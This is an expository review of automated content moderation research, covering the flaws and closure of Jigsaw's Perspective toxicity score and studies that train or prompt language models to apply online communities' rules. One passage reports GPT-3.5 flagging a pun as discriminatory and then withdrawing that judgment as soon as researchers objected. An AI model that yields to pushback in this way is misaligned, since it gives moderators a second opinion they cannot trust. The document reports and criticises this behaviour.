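Jigsaw's definition ties toxicity to the likelihood that people will leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues question whether toxic comments generally make people leave. They cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media. Another study found that toxic conversations on Twitter tended to attract more replies than others.

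This evidence does not rule out that toxicity drives some people away. A racist joke could make its targets leave while others stay to argue or laugh, and total time on the site might rise. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the reader, so a model cannot determine it from the text alone.

The published definition requires both rudeness and a likelihood of driving people away, but Hartmann and colleagues report that the instructions let raters label a comment toxic if either condition applied. A friendly insult that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic because it was rude.

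Researchers then used the score to measure things that Jigsaw had not designed it for. Some used Perspective's "identity attack" score to measure hate speech, usually acknowledging that the two were different. Hartmann and colleagues are more critical of studies that used the general toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without explaining why it was suitable. They cite a study by Gervais and colleagues in which Perspective's F1 score for detecting incivility in tweets from the US Congress did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. Scores also varied between languages. Ghosh and colleagues found that the same insult scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English.

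Even the meaning of the number itself is disputed. Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had adjusted the model's output for this purpose. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw made the adjustment on data in which half the comments were toxic. On such data, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that a comment is toxic. If only 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, the odds become

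(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 0.20,

which is a probability of about 17%. This assumes that the toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those that Jigsaw used. A moderator who took 0.7 to mean "70% likely" would be surprised by how many flags were wrong.

### The same score for training and grading

Hartmann and colleagues' most serious objection is circularity. Researchers used Perspective to label or filter training data, trained models on that data, and then used Perspective to grade the models. A model that copied Perspective's mistakes would get a good grade because the grades contained the same mistakes.

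Suppose Perspective scores a harmless greeting in AAE at 0.8. A filter removes the page that contains it, along with similar pages, and the language model learns to write less AAE. The model's output then contains fewer such greetings, so Perspective gives it a lower toxicity score, and nothing in this process would alert the researcher to the error.

Some detoxification studies used Perspective both to select training data and to measure the results. Gehman and colleagues found that further training on non-toxic web documents reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 0.48 to 0.23, with Perspective scoring both the documents and the model's output. Welbl and colleagues filtered their training data with Perspective because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. They filtered the model's output with a different classifier so that the same tool would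 not be both filter and judge. But that classifier was trained on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had also released, so it may have shared some of Perspective's errors.

Some such results hold up despite the circularity. Human raters in a study by Welbl and colleagues confirmed that detoxification had reduced toxicity. Their ratings also revealed false positives in the automatic scores. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how much the circularity distorted results across the field. Their case rests on examples and on the survey of papers.

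### What the scores were good for

Perspective often agreed with people when the difference between toxic and non-toxic text was clear. *RealToxicityPrompts* compared its scores with the judgments of three of the paper's own researchers. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2, and the correlation between their judgments and the scores was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts. These were small checks by people who had chosen to use the tool, but the larger study by Welbl and colleagues also found that, for a model that had not been detoxified, raters were more likely to call a text toxic if Perspective gave it a higher score.

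This supports using the score to rank comments for a human moderator, who can read the highest-scoring ones first and dismiss the mistakes. It also gives some support to comparing average toxicity between large sets of similar comments, if they were all scored at about the same time. Comparing two months in the same subreddit is safer than comparing English with German, or a forum where many people write AAE with one where few do. The evidence does not justify removing a comment automatically because of its score, since agreement on average is weak evidence of whether a particular community would object to a particular comment.

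Criticism of Perspective can also mislead readers about its competitors. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. A closed tool may have fewer known faults because it has had less scrutiny.

### The closure and what comes next

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced, there is less demand for a separate toxicity tool, and it wants to work on other problems. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February 2026 and will not directly help users move to another service. Researchers who did not save their scores will soon be unable to reproduce them.

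To preserve some of this information, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and released the results for 5.9 million pieces of text. The collection includes Civil Comments, Davidson's tweets, *HateCheck*, EDOS and *RealToxicityPrompts*. It contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective as it was in mid-2026, but not to recover the scores of earlier versions or to score new comments.

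Hartmann and colleagues also propose ten requirements for a successor:

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give each version of the model, data and metric a permanent reference |
| Validity | State what it measures and where it should not be used |
| Contextuality | Consider the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Report how much people agree, not how confident the model is |
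| Multilinguality | Test every language separately and publish the results |
| Independence | Be open-source, belong to no single company and stay separate from the models it grades |
| Transparency | Let outsiders inspect the model, its training data and the raters' instructions |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities and record their disagreements |
| Accountability | Undergo continuous outside audits and publish what changed as a result |
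| Sustainability | Have several funders, so that it survives if one leaves |

Most of these changes would be improvements, but they would be expensive, and the paper does not estimate the cost. Some also conflict with privacy. A tool that accounts for who is speaking and whom they are addressing needs more personal data than one that analyzes only the comment, and the people most at risk from abuse may also be most at risk if that data leaks. Hartmann and colleagues would prefer several tools for specific purposes to another general toxicity score, which seems right because researchers have used Perspective to study so many different questions.

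In 2026 researchers who evaluate language models have a wider choice of tools, although some still use Perspective. The survey's archive includes data from *Aligned Probing*, a 2026 paper that used it for this purpose. The main alternatives have familiar weaknesses:

- **Detoxify**, the most widely used open classifier, learned from Jigsaw's public datasets. Its documentation warns that it tends to treat profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.
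- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind the service's standard name, so scores could shift as Perspective's did.
- **Guard models**, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models that check text against a written policy. Developers can download them and keep the same version.
- **General-purpose language models** can act as judges if a researcher describes what to look for. Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to publish the instructions and settings they use.

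Evaluations of language models have also expanded beyond toxicity. AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, covers AI risk more generally and has numbered versions. HELM had numbered versions too, but its scores still became inconsistent when Jigsaw changed Perspective.

Guard models and language-model judges let whoever writes the instructions decide what counts as a violation. Hartmann and colleagues see a risk for research, because two studies may use the same model with different definitions and fail to record the difference. This flexibility could help forums, because moderators can supply their own definition. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread about using Perspective with the forum software Discourse, one contributor reports that customers already use a language-model tool that does everything Perspective did and can be adapted to each community. Another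 had found an older version of Google's Gemini Flash inadequate for their community and had no other toxicity tool, so moving to language models may not be easy for everyone.

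## Can a model learn a community's norms from its moderators' past decisions?

A model can learn many of a community's norms from the comments its moderators have removed. The moderators know the community, and they remove comments for violations that toxicity raters don't look for, such as jokes in a serious forum. But each removal records only one moderator's decision on one occasion, and a comment may have stayed up because no moderator read it.

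### Borrowing other communities' decisions

*Crossmod* (2019) turns Chandrasekharan and colleagues' method of training one classifier per subreddit into a moderation tool, designed after interviews with 11 moderators. A subreddit chooses how many classifiers must agree before the tool acts on a new comment, and it can start using the tool without any past removals of its own.

With 100 classifiers, a subreddit that required 90 votes would catch mainly slurs and personal attacks, which moderators remove almost everywhere. Requiring only 30 would also catch some comments that break the norms of a smaller group of subreddits, such as a ban on jokes. But the vote count does not show which subreddits' classifiers cast the votes, and no threshold could enforce a rule that no other subreddit has.

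In a simulation with conversations from two very large subreddits, Crossmod had an accuracy of 86% and a recall of over 87.5%. Moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged. This last figure is the most useful because moderators judged the flagged comments directly. Widely shared norms are most likely to fit large subreddits, so Crossmod would probably do less well in a small community with unusual rules. *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities* (2021) reports that Crossmod does not show moderators which part of a comment triggered a flag.

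### A separate model for each community

In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took small language models that anyone can download and fine-tuned them separately for each of 15 popular subreddits. For each subreddit, they used 8,000 of its comments, half of which moderators had removed.

To save computing power, they used *low-rank adaptation*, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of numbers inside a model has about 16.8 million entries. The correction to it is the product of two thin tables, here 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have only about 131,000 entries to train.

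The researchers compared these models with larger general-purpose ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had not been trained on the subreddits' removals. Every model received each test comment, the comment before it and the subreddit's rules. Moderators had removed half of the test comments. The table shows averages for the best small model and for GPT-4o. The small model's precision is calculated from its other two figures.

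| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, trained for each subreddit | 77.9% | About 78% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 76.3% | 44.7% |

In an ordinary subreddit, removed comments are much rarer. If moderators remove 50 of every 1,000 comments and the error rates stay the same, the trained models would flag about 39 of the 50 and 210 others, while GPT-4o would flag 22 of the 50 and about 125 others. In both cases, about 15% of the flags would match a removal. Models trained on local decisions would catch many more violations but give moderators more flags to check.

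The 5% figure in Zhan and colleagues' scenario, or 50 comments in 1,000, may be too high. They base it on Park and colleagues' estimate of how many comments break a widely shared norm, and moderators had left most of those comments up.

The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to GPT-4o. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, but the researchers downloaded the rules from Reddit, apparently in versions from years later. A general-purpose model depends on those rules, whereas the trained models could learn the older standard from the removals. Today's general-purpose models would also probably do better than GPT-4o.

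The small models' accuracy varied widely between subreddits; it was about 91% in r/changemyview but only 60% in r/AskReddit. Even in r/changemyview, they flagged too many short comments, such as "Very succinctly stated" in reply to a comment of more than 300 words. They also missed some comments about wars and gender that the large models caught.

One advantage of a downloaded model is that moderators decide when it changes. GPT-4o's recall on these tests fell from 55.7% to 44.7% between May and August 2024. The newer version missed 2,166 removed comments that the older one had caught.

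### Training on removals and rules together

A model trained only on removals has to be retrained when a community adds a rule. *CPL-NoViD* (He, May and Lerman, 2023) tried to avoid this by including the rule in the training examples. The examples came from *NormVio*, the dataset of removals for which moderators had cited a rule. Each was rewritten as a prompt containing the subreddit's name, the rule and the conversation, and T5, a language model from Google, was trained to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the last comment broke the rule.

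The average F1 across nine types of rule was 78.2%, barely higher than the 77.8% for T5 with an older way of representing the conversation. F1 on hate speech rules fell only slightly, from 78.6% to 77.8%, when those rules were left out of training. Leaving out rules on content, such as bans on low-quality posts, lowered F1 on those rules from 72.2% to 62.4%. Subreddits probably differ more about what counts as low quality than about what counts as hate speech.

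A practical drawback of the question format is that every rule needs its own question, and each question adds another chance of a false alarm. With six rules and an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a harmless comment would have a 26% chance of being flagged.

Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for It*, present ModQ, which considers all of a community's rules together. It comes in two forms, both built on a version of BERT:

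- **ModQ-Extract** receives the comment followed by the full list of rules as one text. It predicts where in that text the broken rule begins and ends, much as a search engine highlights the sentence that answers a question. If the predicted passage overlaps several rules, the program picks the one it covers most fully.
- **ModQ-Select** treats the rules as answers in a multiple-choice test. It gives each pairing of the comment with a rule a score, and picks the rule with the highest score.

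While training ModQ-Extract, the researchers shuffled and renumbered the rules so that the model could not memorise that "rule 3" is often the answer. They also deleted a rule at random, sometimes the one the comment had broken.

The training data came from *NormVio* and from Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run communities similar to Reddit. Lemmy publishes its moderators' actions, and the researchers could recover each community's rules as they stood when a moderator removed a comment. They collected 19,016 removed comments and 21,518 that stayed up, from 413 communities. GPT-4o extracted the rules from the communities' descriptions and was 86.9% accurate in a check of 100 sets of rules.

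The table compares macro F1 for ModQ, CPL-NoViD and the earlier *NormVio* classifiers, which predict only the type of rule broken.

| Data | Category | *NormVio* classifiers | CPL-NoViD | ModQ-Extract | ModQ-Select |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemmy | Not removed | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Lemmy | Incivility | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Reddit | Not removed | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Reddit | Incivility | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
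| Reddit | Off-topic | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

ModQ only slightly outperforms the *NormVio* classifiers in most categories, but it also identifies a specific rule, which a moderator could quote when explaining a removal. It also takes little compute to train. One pass through the data took about an hour on a gaming graphics card.

Samory and colleagues tested ModQ on 20 communities left out of training and, separately, on 20 left-out rules. All the models did worse in both tests, but the two forms of ModQ still outperformed the older models in nearly every category. The rule test was made easier by leaving out only one community's copy of each rule. If the test excluded one community's "Be civil", the model could still have learned from another's. The results are therefore better evidence that ModQ can handle a new mix of familiar rules than that it can handle an entirely new rule.

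### What the models learn from removals

Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, built a model that shows which phrases it associates with removal. During training, they split each comment into a short passage and the remaining text, had the model score each part separately, and added the scores to predict whether moderators removed the whole comment. Because the model has learned to score fragments, they can later use it to score a phrase on its own.

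Each subreddit had its own model, trained on equal numbers of removed and unremoved comments. A score near 0.5 therefore means that a phrase is a weak predictor of whether moderators will remove a comment, and a score near 1 means that it strongly predicts removal.

| Phrase | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|
| "holy shit" | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| "fucked up" | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
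| "Russian" | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| "do you speak english" | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| "Tesla" | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Swearing makes little difference to whether a comment is removed in r/politics, but it predicts removal in r/history. The word "Russian" scores high for removal in r/politics because people accused each other of being Russian spies.

The phrases can also reveal norms that are hard to guess from the written rules. In r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" and "thinking about starting" predict removal, apparently because the subreddit bans separate threads about a member's own team. The same question may be welcome in the right thread, but the model's only input is the comment, so it has learned a phrase that often accompanies a violation rather than the rule itself.

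Learning norms from moderators' past decisions can go badly wrong. Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticising anyone, then tested them on 60 classifiers, each trained on a different subreddit's moderation decisions. Sixteen of the classifiers flagged all 50 comments. Moderators had often removed comments about moderators, many of them presumably complaints, and the classifiers had learned to react to the word. A subreddit that used one of these classifiers could hide a newcomer's question about how to contact the moderators.

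The moderators respond to more than short phrases. When Kim and colleagues restricted their model to three-word windows, its average F1 was 0.69, while an ordinary BERT classifier that used whole comments from the same subreddit averaged 0.81. A BERT classifier trained on all the subreddits together, without their names, scored 0.73. The difference between the two BERT scores is a rough measure of what training on a single subreddit adds.

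### Comments that nobody reviewed

All these systems learn what is acceptable from comments that stayed up, but comments can stay up without a moderator approving them. If Park and colleagues' estimate for 2016 is right, about 250 of the 4,000 unremoved comments used to train each SLM-Mod model were violations labelled as acceptable.

Members of r/changemyview award a "delta" to someone who persuades them, and a rule forbids misusing deltas. Zhan and colleagues' models flagged some jokes about deltas that moderators had left up, though moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data. The researchers concluded that the models were right and the moderators had probably missed these comments, but the test counted the flags as errors.

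Most unreviewed comments are too obviously harmless to teach a model where a community draws the line. *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) examined 49 subreddits that had chosen to publish their moderators' logs, which record approvals as well as removals. Comments that moderators had approved were more toxic and angrier than unreviewed ones and contained more swearing, and in these respects they resembled removed comments.

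Samory trained a simple word-based classifier for each subreddit to separate removed comments from unreviewed ones. The classifiers' median accuracy was 74% on that task, but only 58% when they had to separate removed comments from approved ones. They would have removed over half of the comments moderators had approved. Training on approved comments instead of unreviewed ones raised accuracy on the second task to 66%.

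A stronger model would probably do better, but the same gap could affect any system trained and tested on unreviewed comments, including ModQ, although Samory worked on both studies. The gap may not matter to a moderator who wants software to find suspicious comments among thousands of harmless ones. But if the software is meant to rule on comments that members have reported, the published accuracy could be badly misleading.

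When approvals are unavailable, Samory suggests training on the unremoved comments that other users scored lowest, since these are more likely to be controversial. This raised the share of approved comments that the classifier recognised from 46% to 54%, which is still not much better than chance.

### How often moderators disagree

Moderators also overrule each other. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits with public logs. It counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same comment or post. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions. Since each dispute involves at least two actions, the share of comments and posts in dispute could be closer to 8%.

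Many disputes were between a person and a program, though Alipour and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the share (46% by one count and at least 87% by another). In one of their examples, AutoModerator removed a comment containing "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". Someone who restores that comment is correcting an error rather than disagreeing about a norm.

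Where the log gave a reason, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and organised interference from other subreddits were also more common among disputed cases. Moderators rarely disagreed about formatting or spam. These differences make sense because anyone can count the characters in a title, but deciding whether somebody is trolling requires guessing their intentions.

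When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. A model trained on a dataset that keeps only final decisions will therefore learn slightly more from longer-serving moderators and nothing from the decisions they reversed.

Disagreement limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose a model matched every undisputed decision and guessed on the disputed ones, getting half of them right. If 13.5% of decisions were disputed, its accuracy would be

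86.5% + 13.5% / 2 ≈ 93%.

With 8% disputed, the ceiling would be 96%. The real ceiling may be lower, because the log shows a dispute only if somebody revisits the first decision, and most comments in the data received only one decision. It could also be higher, since a model can learn to predict that a person will reverse a crude filter's mistake. The 24 subreddits were mostly political or controversial, so moderators of a quieter forum may agree more often.

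Alipour and colleagues also asked six language models to approve or remove a balanced sample of 24,000 cases, given each subreddit's description and rules. The best, Llama 70B, had a macro F1 of 0.61 on decisions that human moderators had not disputed and 0.51 on disputes between human moderators, where random guessing would score about 0.50. None of the models had been trained on the subreddits' decisions, and newer models may do better on the undisputed cases. Better models would help less with the disputed cases, because moderators had read the same comment and reached opposite conclusions. Alipour and colleagues suggest sending disputed comments to several moderators, or to more experienced ones.

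### When norms change

A model trained on past decisions can also enforce norms that a community has abandoned. Both *SLM-Mod* and *Decoding the Rule Book* use removals that Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected around the 2016 US presidential election. *Decoding the Rule Book* reports a score for the word "Trump" of 1.00 in r/Games and 0.93 in r/history. Those scores may reflect how moderators treated the word in an unusually heated year better than how they would treat it now.

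Zhan and colleagues suggest retraining the models regularly as new removals accumulate. But if software has already removed most of the comments it classifies as unacceptable, the new data will partly repeat its earlier decisions. Moderators could reduce this risk by reviewing a random sample of comments themselves and training the models on those decisions, including the approvals. ModQ has an advantage when a written rule changes, because moderators can edit the list of rules it receives without retraining it, but this does not help with unwritten norms.

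### Small communities and missing data

Most communities have far too few removals to train a model of their own. *SLM-Mod* needed 4,000 per subreddit. The version of *NormVio* used for ModQ has 19,613 removals from 2,264 subreddits, fewer than nine each on average. When He et al. trained their model on only 10 examples for each type of rule, its average F1 was 53.9%. It was 59.9% with 50 examples and 78.2% with the full dataset.

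A small community could borrow a larger one's model instead. Zhan and colleagues tested this by running each subreddit's model on the others. The best borrowed models for r/movies came from r/nba and r/aww, a subreddit for cute animals, and were right 80% of the time. The average borrowed model was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the large general-purpose models. Similar size, descriptions or rules did not reliably predict which model would transfer well, so a new community would have to label some comments to test a model before choosing it. *MoMoE* (2025) proposes combining several communities' models, with explanations for moderators, so that not every community needs its own.

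Outside researchers have trouble getting data even from large communities. Reddit's moderation logs are visible only to a subreddit's moderators unless they choose to publish them, and approvals leave no public trace. Reddit restricted access to its data in 2023, which made archives harder to use. Because of these restrictions, Samory and colleagues could not retrieve all the subreddits' rules for ModQ, or complete the rules that were cut short in *NormVio*. They did not release their Lemmy data because it could expose the targets of abuse again or lead to retaliation against moderators. Researchers therefore have good reason to keep using the removals from 2016 and 2017, even though they are dated.

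Moderators are in a better position because they can read their own logs, which Samory reports go back 90 days. A subreddit that removes 50 comments a day would have 4,500 removals, enough to train a model like those in *SLM-Mod*. One that removes five a day would need to save its log for more than two years to collect 4,500. The log also shows which comments the moderators approved, and most research datasets lack these.

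## Can a language model apply a community's written rules?

If a community has too few past removals to train its own model, its moderators can instead give its written rules and each new comment to a general-purpose language model, and ask whether the comment breaks any of the rules. Researchers call this *policy-as-prompt* moderation. It needs no training data, and moderators can change the standard by editing a sentence.

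Language models have applied communities' written rules on civility fairly well. They have done much worse with rules such as "no low-effort posts", whose meaning depends on what a community's moderators usually remove.

### Early tests with GPT-3.5

*LLM-Mod* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on 744 posts from nine subreddits. The researchers gave the model a subreddit's guidelines and some examples, then asked whether a post violated any of the guidelines. It flagged 43.1% of the 144 posts that broke a rule and passed 92.3% of the 600 that did not.

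Despite the second figure, most of the model's flags would be wrong in an ordinary subreddit, because violations are rare there. If 50 of 1,000 posts broke a rule, the model would catch about 22 of them at these rates and wrongly flag about 73 of the other 950, so only 23% of its flags would be right.

Neither rate is likely to hold exactly in practice. The acceptable posts were popular ones, which were probably easy to recognize as acceptable. The researchers found only 36 of the violating posts on Reddit. They wrote 47 themselves and had ChatGPT generate 61, which they edited so that no keyword revealed the violation. Only two subreddits supplied posts of both kinds.

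GPT-3.5 recognised that a question about what Alexander the Great would have conquered next was a "what if" question, which r/AskHistorians bans. It did not flag a post in r/changemyview about a friend's belief that running is the best exercise, although the subreddit requires people to hold the views they post. Other rules required information the model did not have. For example, r/OutOfTheLoop may remove questions that people have asked a lot recently, which nobody could tell from a single post.

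The model also changed its judgments easily when challenged. It flagged a pun in r/jokes about working "8 hours gay" as discriminatory, then withdrew the judgment when the researchers objected. A model that agrees with whatever a moderator tells it is of little use as a second opinion.

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, compared GPT-3.5's decisions with those of subreddit moderators. They gave the model the rules of 95 subreddits and tested it on 500 removed and 500 unremoved comments from each. Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected the removed comments, which moderators took down in 2016 and 2017. In the median subreddit, moderators had removed 83% of the comments the model flagged, but the model flagged only 40% of the removed comments. It flagged 68% of them in r/movies and 11% in r/askscience.

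The paper also reports an accuracy of 38% for r/askscience, which would be worse than chance. This does not fit its other figures. With 500 comments of each kind, a recall of 11% means the model caught 55 removed comments. A precision of 87% means it wrongly flagged about 8 others, so it would have classified 547 of the 1,000 correctly, or 55%. The model was poor at finding r/askscience's violations, but it probably was not worse than chance.

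Kumar and colleagues tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 with identical prompts and comments. Median recall fell from 63% to 40% between the two versions, while precision rose from 75% to 83%. Zhan and colleagues found a similar drop in GPT-4o's recall, so moderators who rely on a company's model should expect such changes.

Adding Reddit's general etiquette guidelines to the prompt, or asking the model to think step by step, made little difference in the three subreddits tested. The paper suggests phrasing rules as bans, because GPT-3.5 cited 87% of restrictive rules at least once, compared with 77% of rules that tell people what to do. This is weak evidence, since a model can cite a rule wrongly, and people may break bans more often.

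### A benchmark of 1,989 subreddits

These tests used an old model and at most 95 subreddits, and Cao and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama-2 only on r/AskHistorians. *PluRule* covers far more communities. Kachwala and colleagues built it from replies in which moderators told people that they had broken a rule:

1. They extracted about 10 million moderators' comments from an archive of Reddit and downloaded the subreddits' rules as they stood in November 2025. They left out adult communities and those with fewer than two rules.
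2. They compared the embedding of each moderator's comment with those of the subreddit's rules. They kept close matches and discarded any comment that resembled more than one rule.
3. They treated the comment to which the moderator had replied as a violation. They paired it with a comment from the same discussion to which no moderator had replied.
4. A language model checked whether the moderator was enforcing the rule or merely discussing it. About 82% of the pairs passed.

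The final benchmark contains 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules, from 1,989 subreddits and in nine languages. Each violation is paired with a comment assumed to be compliant. Three of the researchers checked 100 of the matches between violations and rules by hand and found that 96% had the rule the moderator meant.

The test is multiple choice. A model receives the subreddit's description, all its rules, the earlier conversation, and the original post with any images. It must pick the broken rule or "No rules broken". Half the comments break no rules, so a program that always picked "No rules broken" would be right 50% of the time.

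OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 57.6% of the time. It picked the exact rule for 42.6% of the violating comments and passed 72.7% of the compliant ones. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these scores do not show what the best models can do now.

Kachwala and colleagues are a little unfair in describing GPT-5.2 as only slightly better than the trivial program, which never finds a violation. GPT-5.2 picks the right rule for 42.6% of violating comments, while random guessing among seven or eight rules and "No rules broken" would do so for about 12%. If violations count twice as much as compliant comments, GPT-5.2 scores 52.6% and the trivial program 33.3%. This weighting increases GPT-5.2's lead from about 8 points to 19, although the paper presents it as making the results look worse.

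False alarms are a more serious problem. If 50 of 1,000 comments broke a rule, GPT-5.2 would wrongly flag about 259 of the other 950. Even if it flagged all 50 violations, only 16% of its flags would be correct. Its false alarm rate might be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose compliant comments from the same discussions as the violations and preferred those with low vote scores.

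Accuracy varied with the type of rule:

| Type of rule | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Civility | 69% |
| Language | 66% |
| Self-promotion | 63% |
| Providing evidence | 47% |
| Relevance | 44% |
| Low effort | 43% |

Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models do better with universal rules than with local ones. Rules on civility and self-promotion are the most widespread, and GPT-5.2 did well on both. But across all types of rule, accuracy was only weakly correlated with how many subreddits had that type of rule, and the correlation was statistically significant for only one model.

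The difference may depend more on what information a model needs. An insult is usually visible in the comment itself. Judging whether a comment is relevant or "low effort" requires knowing how far the community lets members stray from the subject and how much effort is normal there. The surrounding conversation evidently supplies little of this information, since adding the thread, the original post, labels for the participants and the images raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by less than 3 points.

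*PluRule* does not show how much the written rules helped, because the models received them in every version of the test. GPT-5.2 might have recognised many civility violations from a general notion of civility. Repeating the test with only the names of the rules would help to show how much their full text contributes.

### Picking the wrong rule

In one example from *PluRule*, users of r/santamonica, a subreddit for the Californian city, were discussing a lawsuit over a hotel's redevelopment. One user argued that hotels bring in customers and tax revenue. Another wrote, "You must work for Dell", claimed that Dell had avoided taxes on the hotel, and called him a "right wing a-hole".

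Two of the subreddit's seven rules are relevant. One requires users to respect each other and avoid personal attacks. The other forbids accusing people of being paid shills, without proof, just because they disagree.

The benchmark's correct answer is the rule on shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule on respect because it took "right wing a-hole" for a personal attack. But that insult was aimed at Dell, who does not appear to be a user of the subreddit. The accusation about working for Dell targeted a fellow user and arguably broke both rules, so the model seems to have reached a defensible answer for a bad reason.

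*PluRule* counts an answer as a complete failure if it flags a violating comment under the wrong rule. A moderator might still find that answer useful, because it would bring the comment to their attention in the review queue. GPT-5.2 flagged at least 43% of the benchmark's violating comments, and possibly many more under a neighbouring rule. The exact rule matters more when software removes a comment automatically and has to tell the commenter why.

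### Old comments and new rules

The moderators' replies date from 2005 to early 2023, but the rules are from November 2025. Matching replies to rules by meaning can handle a rule that moderators have reworded or renumbered, but it cannot detect that a rule did not exist at the time. Suppose a subreddit banned memes in 2024, and a meme from 2019 appears in the benchmark as a compliant comment. A model that flags it has correctly applied the rules it received, but the benchmark counts this as a false alarm.

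The human check of 100 matches shows that the benchmark usually identifies the rule a moderator had in mind, but it does not show that every other rule on the list was in force.

Kachwala and colleagues also excluded comments that the archive recorded as removed, because they needed the full text. Like *NormVio*, their dataset also lacks comments that moderators removed without explanation, so the remaining violations are probably milder than usual. GPT-5.2 might do better on the missing slurs and threats. Some of its apparent false alarms may be violations that no moderator saw.

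### Adding earlier decisions to the rules

Mazzoni and Failla tested whether *precedents*, earlier moderation decisions, can help models apply a community's rules, as rulings in similar cases help courts apply laws. They used two "System One Models", Jev and Laya, which accept instructions in ordinary language but return a choice or a probability instead of text.

For each comment, software retrieved the five most similar comments from the same subreddit, together with the decision on each. The key comparison is between a model that received all the rules and one that received all the rules plus these precedents, with the same possible answers. The table shows how often each model picked exactly the right one:

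| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, with precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large subreddits in *PluRule* | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| *PluRule* test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents helped Jev in all three tests. In the six large subreddits, which include r/changemyview and r/excel, Jev picked the right rule for 62% of violations with precedents, up from 37% without them, and passed about as many compliant comments. Laya gained much less from precedents and did slightly worse with them in the large subreddits.

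The gain on the *PluRule* test set probably understates how much precedents can help an established community. Of the 1,989 subreddits in the test, 1,128 have only one pair of comments in the whole benchmark, so there were no precedents to retrieve. These subreddits account for about 40% of the test. If precedents made no difference to their comments, the average gain on the rest of the test was nearly 9 points rather than 5.

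Even with precedents, Jev had a lower overall accuracy than GPT-5.2 with rules alone, although it picked the right rule for slightly more of the violations (43.9% vs. 42.6%). Mazzoni and Failla did not test GPT-5.2 with precedents. A stronger model might gain less from precedents because it already interprets the rules better, or it might gain more because it can use the precedents better.

Another of their results overstates Jev's performance. With precedents but no written rules, its accuracy on the test set was 58.3%, slightly above GPT-5.2's. In that version, Jev could choose only "No rules broken" or a rule that the retrieved comments had broken. As a result, it passed 90% of compliant comments but found the right rule for only 26.5% of violations.

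### Why examples can help where rules do not

A model given only a subreddit's rule "No low-effort comments" might reasonably flag the reply "Same here". If it is also given past decisions in which moderators left up "Me too" and removed "lol", it can infer that a short reply is acceptable as long as it answers the question. The moderators could have written that into the rule, but they may never have noticed that they make the distinction.

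Precedents also show which of two overlapping rules moderators tend to cite. GPT-5.2 might have picked the right rule in r/santamonica if its input had included a precedent involving an accusation about paid shills.

This seems to explain much of the improvement on Facebook's policy, where the models had to choose among 41 categories of violation. With the written policy alone, Jev detected 98% of the violating sentences but picked the right category for only 28%. Adding precedents mostly helped it name the violation. Its accuracy at picking the exact answer rose by 22 points, while its accuracy at separating violations from harmless sentences rose by about 5.

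The full text of the rules added little once Jev had precedents labelled with the rules' names. When Mazzoni and Failla added the written descriptions and kept the possible answers the same, accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the large subreddits and barely changed in the other two tests. On Facebook's policy, Jev was about as accurate when arbitrary codes replaced the category names, so it must have learned what the codes meant from the examples.

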